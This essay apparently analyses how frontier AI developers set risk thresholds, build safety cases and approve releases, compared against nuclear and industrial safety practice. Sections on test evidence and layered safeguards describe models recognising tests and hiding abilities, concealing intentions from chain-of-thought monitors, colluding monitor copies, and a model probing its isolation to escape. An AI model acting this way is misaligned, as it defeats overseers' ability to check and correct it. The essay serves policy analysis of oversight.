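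The responses differ more. OpenAI's Critical threshold is the only one in the table with an explicit halt to development. Google's safeguards against misuse apply only to external releases. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows further development and internal use without them if the company adequately protects the weights.

Google comes closest to the language of older industries, referring to "expected harm" and requiring an "acceptable level" of residual risk. But it gives no number for either, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A Google executive and an outside critic could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model meets the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 revision, similarly complains that it is very unclear what level of assurance OpenAI's misuse safeguards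 must provide.

### What critics say is missing

Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds reflect whether a model could cause harm but often leave out circumstances such as who wants to attack and what defences exist. Safeguards then become hard to justify or adjust, because nobody has tied them to a particular way people might die. Thresholds are also poorly suited to harms that performance tests wouldn't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

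The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to leave a safety margin, since a model may improve after its assessment, testers may fail to bring out its full abilities, and users may get around its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that company thresholds often lack such a margin. Google partly provides one by setting earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level, but these don't protect against safeguards that turn out weaker than expected.

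They also find that companies apply thresholds inconsistently and rarely add up different risks. A model could reach 90% of the tolerable risk for each of four dangers and pass four separate checks, even though its total risk would be 3.6 times what the company would tolerate from any one of them. Adding up risks is difficult when nobody has measured them individually, but a company that uses separate thresholds avoids this difficulty only by ignoring the total.

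The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to prohibit superintelligence, also grades AI companies. In the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, no company scored above a D for existential safety. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, asked for proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below 1 in 100 million, which he compared with the standard for nuclear reactors. The institute campaigns against the work it grades, so its grades are not neutral, but Russell's figure isn't extreme by the standards of older industries. If loss of control could kill everyone, scaling HSE's limit in proportion to deaths would give a limit 8,000 times stricter than his.

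A developer could base its capability thresholds on rough estimates of risk, even if those estimates are too uncertain to prove that any one release is safe. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method for making such estimates. Researchers choose an attack scenario, divide it into steps, estimate each step's chance of success without AI, and use test results to estimate how much an AI model changes that chance. Other researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyber risk. Rough figures can seem more precise than they are, so the developer would need to publish the range as well as the best estimate.

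### Learning from imperfect commitments

Capability thresholds are usually part of an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay if it doesn't. Anthropic built its original September 2023 policy on this structure.

Holden Karnofsky defended the approach in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He argued that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does, and that the commitment places little burden on companies if the dangerous ability never appears. He accepted that the early versions were rough, but thought companies would find the problems by using them and regulators could later build on what had worked.

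Anthropic's record partly supports him. After a year, the company reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin its policy called for. Without the policy, outsiders would probably never have learned of these failures. But at least one correction loosened the rules. Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. It also admitted that its methods couldn't yet confidently predict the safety margin.

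In May 2026, Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old wording focused on helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new one requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification, but replacing a specialist sounds harder than helping a team that already has experts. The wording matters now because the company's Claude Mythos Preview has likely crossed the lower threshold, for known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessments.

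On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet a Critical threshold, the company's highest. The threshold was for cyberattacks rather than biology, and meeting it required stronger safeguards. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released another model at the same level, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users with the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The commitment therefore led to more protection, but OpenAI could still sell a Critical model to a mass market at half the price of its predecessor. Whether that is reassuring depends on how well the safeguards work, which the threshold does not measure.

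OpenAI had already begun rewriting the framework by then, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026). The company had good reason to revise its rules after its models broke into Hugging Face. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer changed a rule because it learned from experience or because the rule had become inconvenient. It would help if developers assessed each new model under both the old and the new wording whenever they changed a threshold, and published both results.

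### Who may set the limit for other people

HSE treats consent as a matter of degree. Its upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers because the public has the risk imposed on it, while workers are at least paid for their exposure and can, in principle, leave.

HSE describes the upper limit as based mainly on equity and the region below it mainly on usefulness. Large benefits to society can therefore justify exposing someone to a moderate risk, but not normally to one above the limit. This partly answers the objection that cost-benefit analysis lets gains for some people cancel out deaths among others.

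Requiring everyone to agree to a risk would be impossible, because a single resident could then forbid a power station, or any aircraft that might crash on their house. The practical question is who may accept a risk on other people's behalf. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 came from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Specialists estimated the danger, Parliament discussed their reports, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. Residents who disagreed knew which politicians had made the decision and could vote against them. Similarly, in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

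AI companies currently set their own limits. In a May document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) said that its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The best argument for this arrangement is that developers know their models better than anyone else and can update a threshold within weeks. That expertise qualifies them to estimate a risk, but it gives them no special insight into how much risk other people, such as a farmer in Kenya, should have to bear.

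A government has a better claim to set the limit, but only on behalf of its own people. The residents of Canvey Island could vote in British elections. But all four companies in the table are based in the United States, which has about 4% of the people a pandemic could reach. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to involve the public through panels of people with different interests. An international panel like this could recommend a limit, but no government would have to adopt it.

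Even without agreement on a limit, governments could require each developer to publish the yearly probability of mass death that it considers acceptable. The European code allows companies to express a risk as a percentage, but it also allows words such as "moderate", which people can't dispute in the way they could dispute a figure such as 1 in 1,000.

A strict limit also affects people who had no say in it, such as patients waiting for a treatment that a withheld model might have helped to find. HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants suggests one way to take account of such losses. HSE generally advises against new homes where the yearly risk of death is above 1 in 100,000, a limit ten times stricter than its upper limit for the public. The limit is stricter because people lose relatively little if permission is refused before anyone has built or moved in. By the same reasoning,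 a regulator could hold a model that nobody yet depends on to a stricter limit than one that hospitals already use every day.

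## Safety cases and how far they can be trusted

A limit on risk is only useful if someone can show that a system stays within it. Companies in several dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and carmakers, healthcare providers and others have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

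A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the argument has a serious gap, reviewers can refuse permission even though nobody has seen the system do anything wrong. The developer chooses how to make the argument, so reviewers have to judge whether the argument's reasons support its claim, which is harder than checking that the developer ran a fixed list of tests.

### A case for a model that might help make a weapon

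In a safety case, a developer claims that a particular system is safe in a particular setting for a stated period. The developer backs the claim with evidence, mostly test results, records and expert judgement, and gives an argument for why that evidence supports it. The case also depends on assumptions, which the developer has not shown to be true.

A safety case can easily leave out the argument that links its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. In biology, a model might answer only 30% of questions about failed laboratory procedures correctly. That score is little evidence of safety without an explanation of why a person who gets bad advice 70% of the time couldn't still make a pathogen.

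Suppose a developer claims that selling access to a model for the next six months won't raise the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by more than 1 in 100,000. The developer could support this claim in three ways.

| Argument | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't help enough | Novices do no better at the hard laboratory steps with the model than without it | The tests cover the steps that matter and bring out everything the model can do |
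| Safeguards stop the help | Hired attackers fail to get dangerous answers past the refusals and filters | Real attackers are no more skilled or patient, and nobody steals the weights |
| The developer catches misuse in time | Monitors find planted attempts, and staff quickly close the accounts | Making a weapon takes much longer than noticing the attempt |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability safety cases, which rest on the model's limits, from control safety cases, which rest on protective measures. An inability case is the simplest to make, but it is also the first to become outdated, because further training or better tools can give a model an ability it lacked when the developer tested it.

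*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) outlines the argument from safeguards. It aims to show that misuse of a safeguarded model doesn't raise risk by more than a set amount, and it divides this claim into smaller ones that a developer can test. It also allows the developer a month to notice and correct a rise in risk, but describes this period as an arbitrary placeholder for however long a real company would need.

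Catching misuse in time is the weakest of the three for biological weapons, because closing a user's account stops them only if they still need more help.

Developers can also make comparative arguments backed by benchmarking, a type that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) catalogues. A developer might argue that its model adds little to what a rival's model already offers. Such an argument, like the European railway rule, allows the total risk to rise.

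### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have left out most of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. A developer tests a finished model, finds nothing bad enough to block its release, and argues that it is safe. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because its designers made careful decisions for years before the tests, which confirm their work. Engineers also keep the safety case up to date until they retire the system.

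This is a fair criticism, although AI developers can't copy the method completely. An engineer chooses the shape of a turbine blade and can calculate the stress on it, but AI developers don't choose each of a model's abilities and have to discover many of them by testing. Some design decisions can still support a safety case. For example, a company that keeps material on pathogens out of the training data has a reason, independent of test scores, to expect the model to be weak at making them.

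Safety engineers also worry about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but a reader who has only the finished document may not be able to tell whether it is one.

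### When the argument itself is wrong

Suppose the developer's calculation is careful and puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the argument is sound. The full risk also includes what might happen if it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A developer might argue in a safety case that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1 in 10,000. This is about a hundred times the claimed risk, and about 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

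| Claimed risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Risk the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 900 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.01% | about 1 in 500,000 |

A developer gains almost nothing by lowering its estimate of catastrophic risk from one in a million to one in a billion, because the argument behind the estimate may be flawed. It does much better to have someone look for mistakes, or to arrange things so that a mistake would do less harm. Allowing for a flawed argument hardly matters when the claimed risk is a modest 1 in 1,000. But to meet a limit of 1 in 100 million a year, the developer would need something like a 1-in-10,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1-in-10,000 annual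 risk of catastrophe if it is.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw in a safety case isn't a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a mistake can kill. Safety arguments about frontier models are much newer than biomedical research or hospital dosing, and fewer people check them.

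The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from how fast it loses heat, but his theory was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

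A safety case for an AI model can go wrong in the same three ways. It may rest on the false assumption that laboratory tests predict what a skilled user could do with the model. It may include the right tests but omit a route by which someone could make a weapon. Or a bug may mark correct answers as wrong. If the assumption, the list of routes and the scoring each have a 99% chance of being sound given that the others are, there is still about a 3% chance that at least one is wrong.

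One objection is that a mistake might just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This holds for a claimed risk of 50%, but a risk claimed to be one in a billion can hardly be any lower. Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to disaster, so not dropping one is just as likely to cause it, and the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for an AI model that can help with the hard steps of making a pathogen, because that help is a plausible mechanism for disaster.

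If the argument is flawed, the risk is therefore easier to estimate for AI misuse than for exotic physics. In the earlier invented example, 20 groups a year try to use a model to cause a pandemic, and 1 in 1,000 of those that get past the safeguards succeeds. If a safety case concludes that only 1 attempt in 10,000 gets past them, the yearly risk would be 1 in 500,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the case is wrong and the safeguards barely work, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000.

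### Two arguments that the planet would survive

In 1942, three years before anyone tested an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that one might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe checked the idea and rejected it because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. The bomb's own designers reviewed the danger while working in secret and trying to finish the bomb before the war ended.

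Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the United States tested one bomb and dropped two more on Japan. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature. They also acknowledged that they could be wrong, writing that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable. These caveats were honest, but they would have been more useful to have before the test.

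Later physicists have agreed with the conclusion, so critics mostly object to the procedure. The laboratory that produced this argument later overlooked lithium-7, in 1954. If there was a 1% chance of a similar oversight in 1945, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster given one, the risk was 1 in 100,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that is 23,000 expected deaths. Both probabilities are guesses, and the true risk may have been far lower. But the safe outcome is very weak evidence that the review was good enough, because even at a risk of 1 in 100,000 the air would almost certainly not have caught fire.

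The reviews of particle colliders were public and more thorough, and critics still found mistakes in them. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists examined whether it might create planet-destroying strangelets. Their best reassurance was that cosmic rays, particles from space, have been colliding with the Moon and stars for billions of years, often at higher energies, without destroying them.

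An analysis by Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz formed a key part of RHIC's safety report and addressed a gap in the reassurance drawn from cosmic rays. Fragments from cosmic-ray collisions usually fly off at great speed, while a collider could leave slow ones that have more time to react with ordinary matter. They estimated how many strangelets would form in open space, slow down and end up inside new stars, then compared the result with how often stars explode. From this, they put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year the collider ran.

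The argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed. Even if the risk given a flaw were only 1 in 100,000, the total risk would be about 15 times the published limit.

Adrian Kent reported in 2004 that different versions of the paper and the Brookhaven report had misstated the probabilities. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper problem. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed this way, anyone able to discuss it would live on one that had survived. After correcting for this effect, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, which is lower than the original limit. A seriously flawed argument can therefore still reach a reassuring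 conclusion that is true, so the formula needs the risk if the argument is flawed as well as the chance that it is flawed.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the CERN laboratory runs near Geneva, would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments against this that didn't all depend on the same physics. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones produced by cosmic rays. Stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

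Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano mentioned figures below 1 in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford. The paper argues that a number that small is not robust, because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much larger.

Ord and colleagues praised the LHC review but didn't think it should be the final word. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the review's argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. Many physicists would probably put the probability far lower, since nobody has a well-supported theory in which the collider destroys the Earth. Neither side can measure this probability, and the 10^40 figure doesn't help to settle the disagreement.

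### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On September 28, 2026, shortly after pausing its most advanced training, OpenAI proposed moving this kind of review to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict and makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power difficult to match.

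The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. Someone from another team would then look for flaws in the case and estimate the risk separately in a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. The case would next go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If someone later discovered a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company would begin a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. A run would also pause automatically if nobody responded to a priority alert in time.

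The dissent report is probably the most valuable part, because it reduces the chance that a flaw goes unnoticed. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with the two teams repeatedly criticizing each other's work. But the OpenAI dissenter works for the same company as the authors, knows much the same things and may share their blind spots.

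The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called them a good list and far better than current practice, but doubted that completing every item would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list covers the dangers its writers thought of, and a much more capable model might find others. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is still evidence against the argument that training made the model well behaved.

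OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. Whether these measures improve safety in practice depends partly on the people who write and read the safety cases. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October that AI firms weren't "nearly careful enough" and that new rules alone wouldn't fix their culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

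### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A chief scientist can use a veto well only if they understand what they are approving. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case no longer proves that somebody understood the system, because companies work under severe time pressure and AI tools can now produce documents that seem coherent although no person has thought them through. People used to assume that a good safety case was proof of understanding because nobody could have written it otherwise.

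Their August 2026 paper proposes that the decision-maker write a statement defending the claim that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement must cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, the decision-maker should be able to explain the reasoning, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it, and say how to revise it. Possible tests include defending the case without AI help and finding the error in a plausible piece of AI-written reasoning.

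Nobody can understand every detail, so the decision-maker also notes in the statement what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. They may rely on an expert, but must explain why that expert deserves trust.

A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks in a role-play about an invented company, RobotCorp, whose chief executive wanted to use a Google coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. Google DeepMind had already published a safety case arguing that this model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against the people it serves. But that case covered Google's internal use. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team eventually replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to invest in better controls and gather more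 evidence.

This was a small exercise, and its designers judged their own method. They also devised tests of understanding but did not try them on anyone, so there is no evidence yet that the tests can distinguish executives who are well informed from those who are only confident. The RobotCorp example is still useful because a busy executive could easily have read the conclusion of Google's case and assumed that it applied.

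### Why test results are weaker evidence than before

Most of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, which are informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. Models can now sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a model that would misbehave in real use might behave well or hide an ability during the test.

Suppose 95% of safe models pass a test and only 10% of unsafe ones do. A pass is then 9.5 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the unsafe models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do, 55% of them pass, and a pass is only about 1.7 times as likely from a safe model. In the earlier example, where wrongly allowing an unsafe model carried a loss of 10,000, the developer needed evidence about five times as likely from a safe model, so a pass would no longer be enough.

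OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and setting levels at which this would block a run. One of the main ways to check is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. But that evidence is also getting weaker. If an automated grader sees the reasoning during training and penalises bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. OpenAI therefore recommends that graders not see the reasoning.

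Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in early September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. A month later, the company's research leaders agreed that keeping models monitorable would take an industry-wide commitment, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has since proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before their models pass shared limits, and that the first check cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the limit or how to pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

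### Whether several layers can make up for it

Developers reply that no single test or safeguard has to be reliable if there are enough of them. OpenAI uses several layers, including secure test environments, monitoring and training for good behaviour, so that one can limit the damage when another fails. It cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of why secure test environments aren't enough by themselves. The arguments about black holes were layered in the same way, and Ord and colleagues agree that a second argument lowers the chance of an overall mistake if it is independent of the first.

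If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous attempts, and their failures are unrelated, only 1 attempt in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if there is also a 2% chance of a problem that defeats every layer at once, the chance that an attempt succeeds is about 2.1%, and two more layers of the same quality would only lower it to about 2%.

In the biological weapons case, theft of the model's weights would defeat two of the three arguments at once, because the thief gets a model without the company's filters, account checks or monitoring. The argument that the model lacks the ability would still hold, so it is useful to combine it with the other two. If the tests missed an ability, the filters might still block the dangerous answers. They are less likely to do so if the people who designed the tests also trained the filters and overlooked the same route to a weapon both times.

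Loss of control is harder to rule out, because the model itself can cause several safeguards to fail together. A capable model trying to escape might behave well in tests, keep its plans out of its written reasoning and search for gaps in its isolation. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may fail to report the other copy's actions. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. This is a good way to find gaps, but it only works if those models make a real effort. Outside assessors can provide more independent evidence. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, plans to test claims at OpenAI, including that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

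When a developer can't make its argument much more reliable, it can still reduce the harm that would result if the argument is wrong. In the example with 20 dangerous groups and a 5% chance that the safeguards barely work, the yearly risk was about 1 in 1,000. If the developer sells the model only to vetted laboratories, and vetting keeps out 19 of the 20 groups, the risk falls to about 1 in 20,000, even though the evidence about the safeguards is no better. That figure holds only if the vetting works this well and nobody steals the weights.

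## How developers decide, and what they have decided

At the leading AI companies, an executive or a small group of executives decides whether to accept each safety case, following a procedure that the company wrote and can change.

### Sign-off at Anthropic

Anthropic bases its decisions on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's specialists assess the models and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. After receiving this feedback, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether to go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

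Sending the feedback along makes it hard for executives to hide a serious objection, but the directors normally see it only after the decision. The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only if a major role in the case for going ahead is played by marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. An extra check is sensible here because the argument gets easier to make as rivals get more reckless. But whether marginal risk played a major role is a judgement call, and the RSO makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy.

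The RSO also approves individual development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough staff and money, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. This is a lot of responsibility for one employee. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive, who presumably has more power.

Anthropic releases many models between Risk Reports, and it must publish a separate risk analysis for any that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If only its own staff use the model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated AI research. The company could therefore use a model internally for a month or more before outsiders learn of the added risk.

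Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. A review is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. They can't block anything, and they may receive the report only after the executives have approved it.

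Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its stock market filing describes who controls the company, and therefore the policy, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. A company made up of the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The trust's five members, who have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. On paper, they could install directors who would replace a reckless chief executive. However, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The trust is therefore a much weaker check on a company united against it than on a single executive.

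In the Fortune commentary *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, which they can't learn from a description of voting rights.

### The risk-benefit determination

Each Risk Report must explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. This replaced a stricter standard in version 2.2 of the policy, which applied when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In that version, Anthropic described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The company now weighs risks against benefits instead of setting a limit on risk, so a large benefit can justify a large risk.

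Anthropic's website describes Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but version 3.4 doesn't require a number for the risks or the benefits. In one published report, Anthropic covers the risks from known and new biological and chemical weapons in separate chapters. It covers the benefits in a shared chapter, under the heading "Benefits from Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company", which begins with the company's strategy.

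If a developer weighs a model's expected harm against the benefits of the whole company, almost any single release can pass. Suppose, in invented units, that the world gains 1,000 from having Anthropic at the frontier, and that one new model would add 10 to this while causing an expected harm of 40. A decision about that model should compare the harm of 40 with the added benefit of 10, not with the total of 1,000.

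Anthropic could reply that a company that keeps withholding its models soon falls behind the frontier, so each release protects part of the 1,000. This is a fair point about a long series of refusals, but it's weaker for a single model, because Anthropic held one back for four months in 2026 and stayed at the frontier.

Estimates of the risks have become less certain too. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and that ruling it out took more subjective assessments than it would like. In its August report, the company described an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. It was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to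 release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A test that every new model passes can't show how much more dangerous the latest one is, so executives have to rely more on their own judgement.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another developer would change the threshold. He takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a more sympathetic review, calls the Risk Reports valuable for transparency, though they rest largely on what the company says about itself. It says an honest account of what a company will do is better than a strict promise the company won't keep. That seems right, but a strict promise would at least let outsiders catch a company breaking it.

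### Sign-off at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides and can reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 and has since added other checks. Its September guidelines let any one of several senior leaders veto a reinforcement learning run, and by November it required a safety review before using a model internally and another before releasing it to the public.

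Giving each leader a veto is stricter than letting one person decide. If four leaders each independently have a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will. If each would also wrongly stop 5% of safe runs, together they would stop 19%. But the leaders read the same documents and work for the same company, so both figures are probably too high.

Google DeepMind has relied more on committees. Its February 2025 framework required internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. A committee may be harder to pressure than one executive, but outsiders have a harder time knowing whom to hold responsible.

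Anthropic's trustees have the closest thing to an outside veto at any of the three companies, but only when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk. In all other cases, the people who approve a release work for the company or sit on its board.

### Early cases

OpenAI had no such procedure in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear looks exaggerated now that far stronger models are free to use. But OpenAI could reverse its decision to withhold GPT-2 at any time, unlike a decision to release the weights.

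OpenAI faced a similar choice in July 2025 with an open-weights model it had already delayed once. Days before the planned launch, Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and didn't know how long this would take (PhoneArena, *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*). It released the model in early August, about three weeks late.

Written rules had a clearer effect on Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID. Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. The company applied these protections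 as a precaution, as it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for requiring them.

However, Anthropic had also changed its rules before the release. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give early warning. It had dropped this promise by then, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Eight days before the release, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger was large numbers of people getting past its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake in the standard or adjusting it to what the company could meet.

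OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The company treated it as High-risk in biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm, and added the corresponding safeguards. It did the same for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In all three cases, the developer still released the model, but with added safeguards.

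### Holding back Claude Mythos

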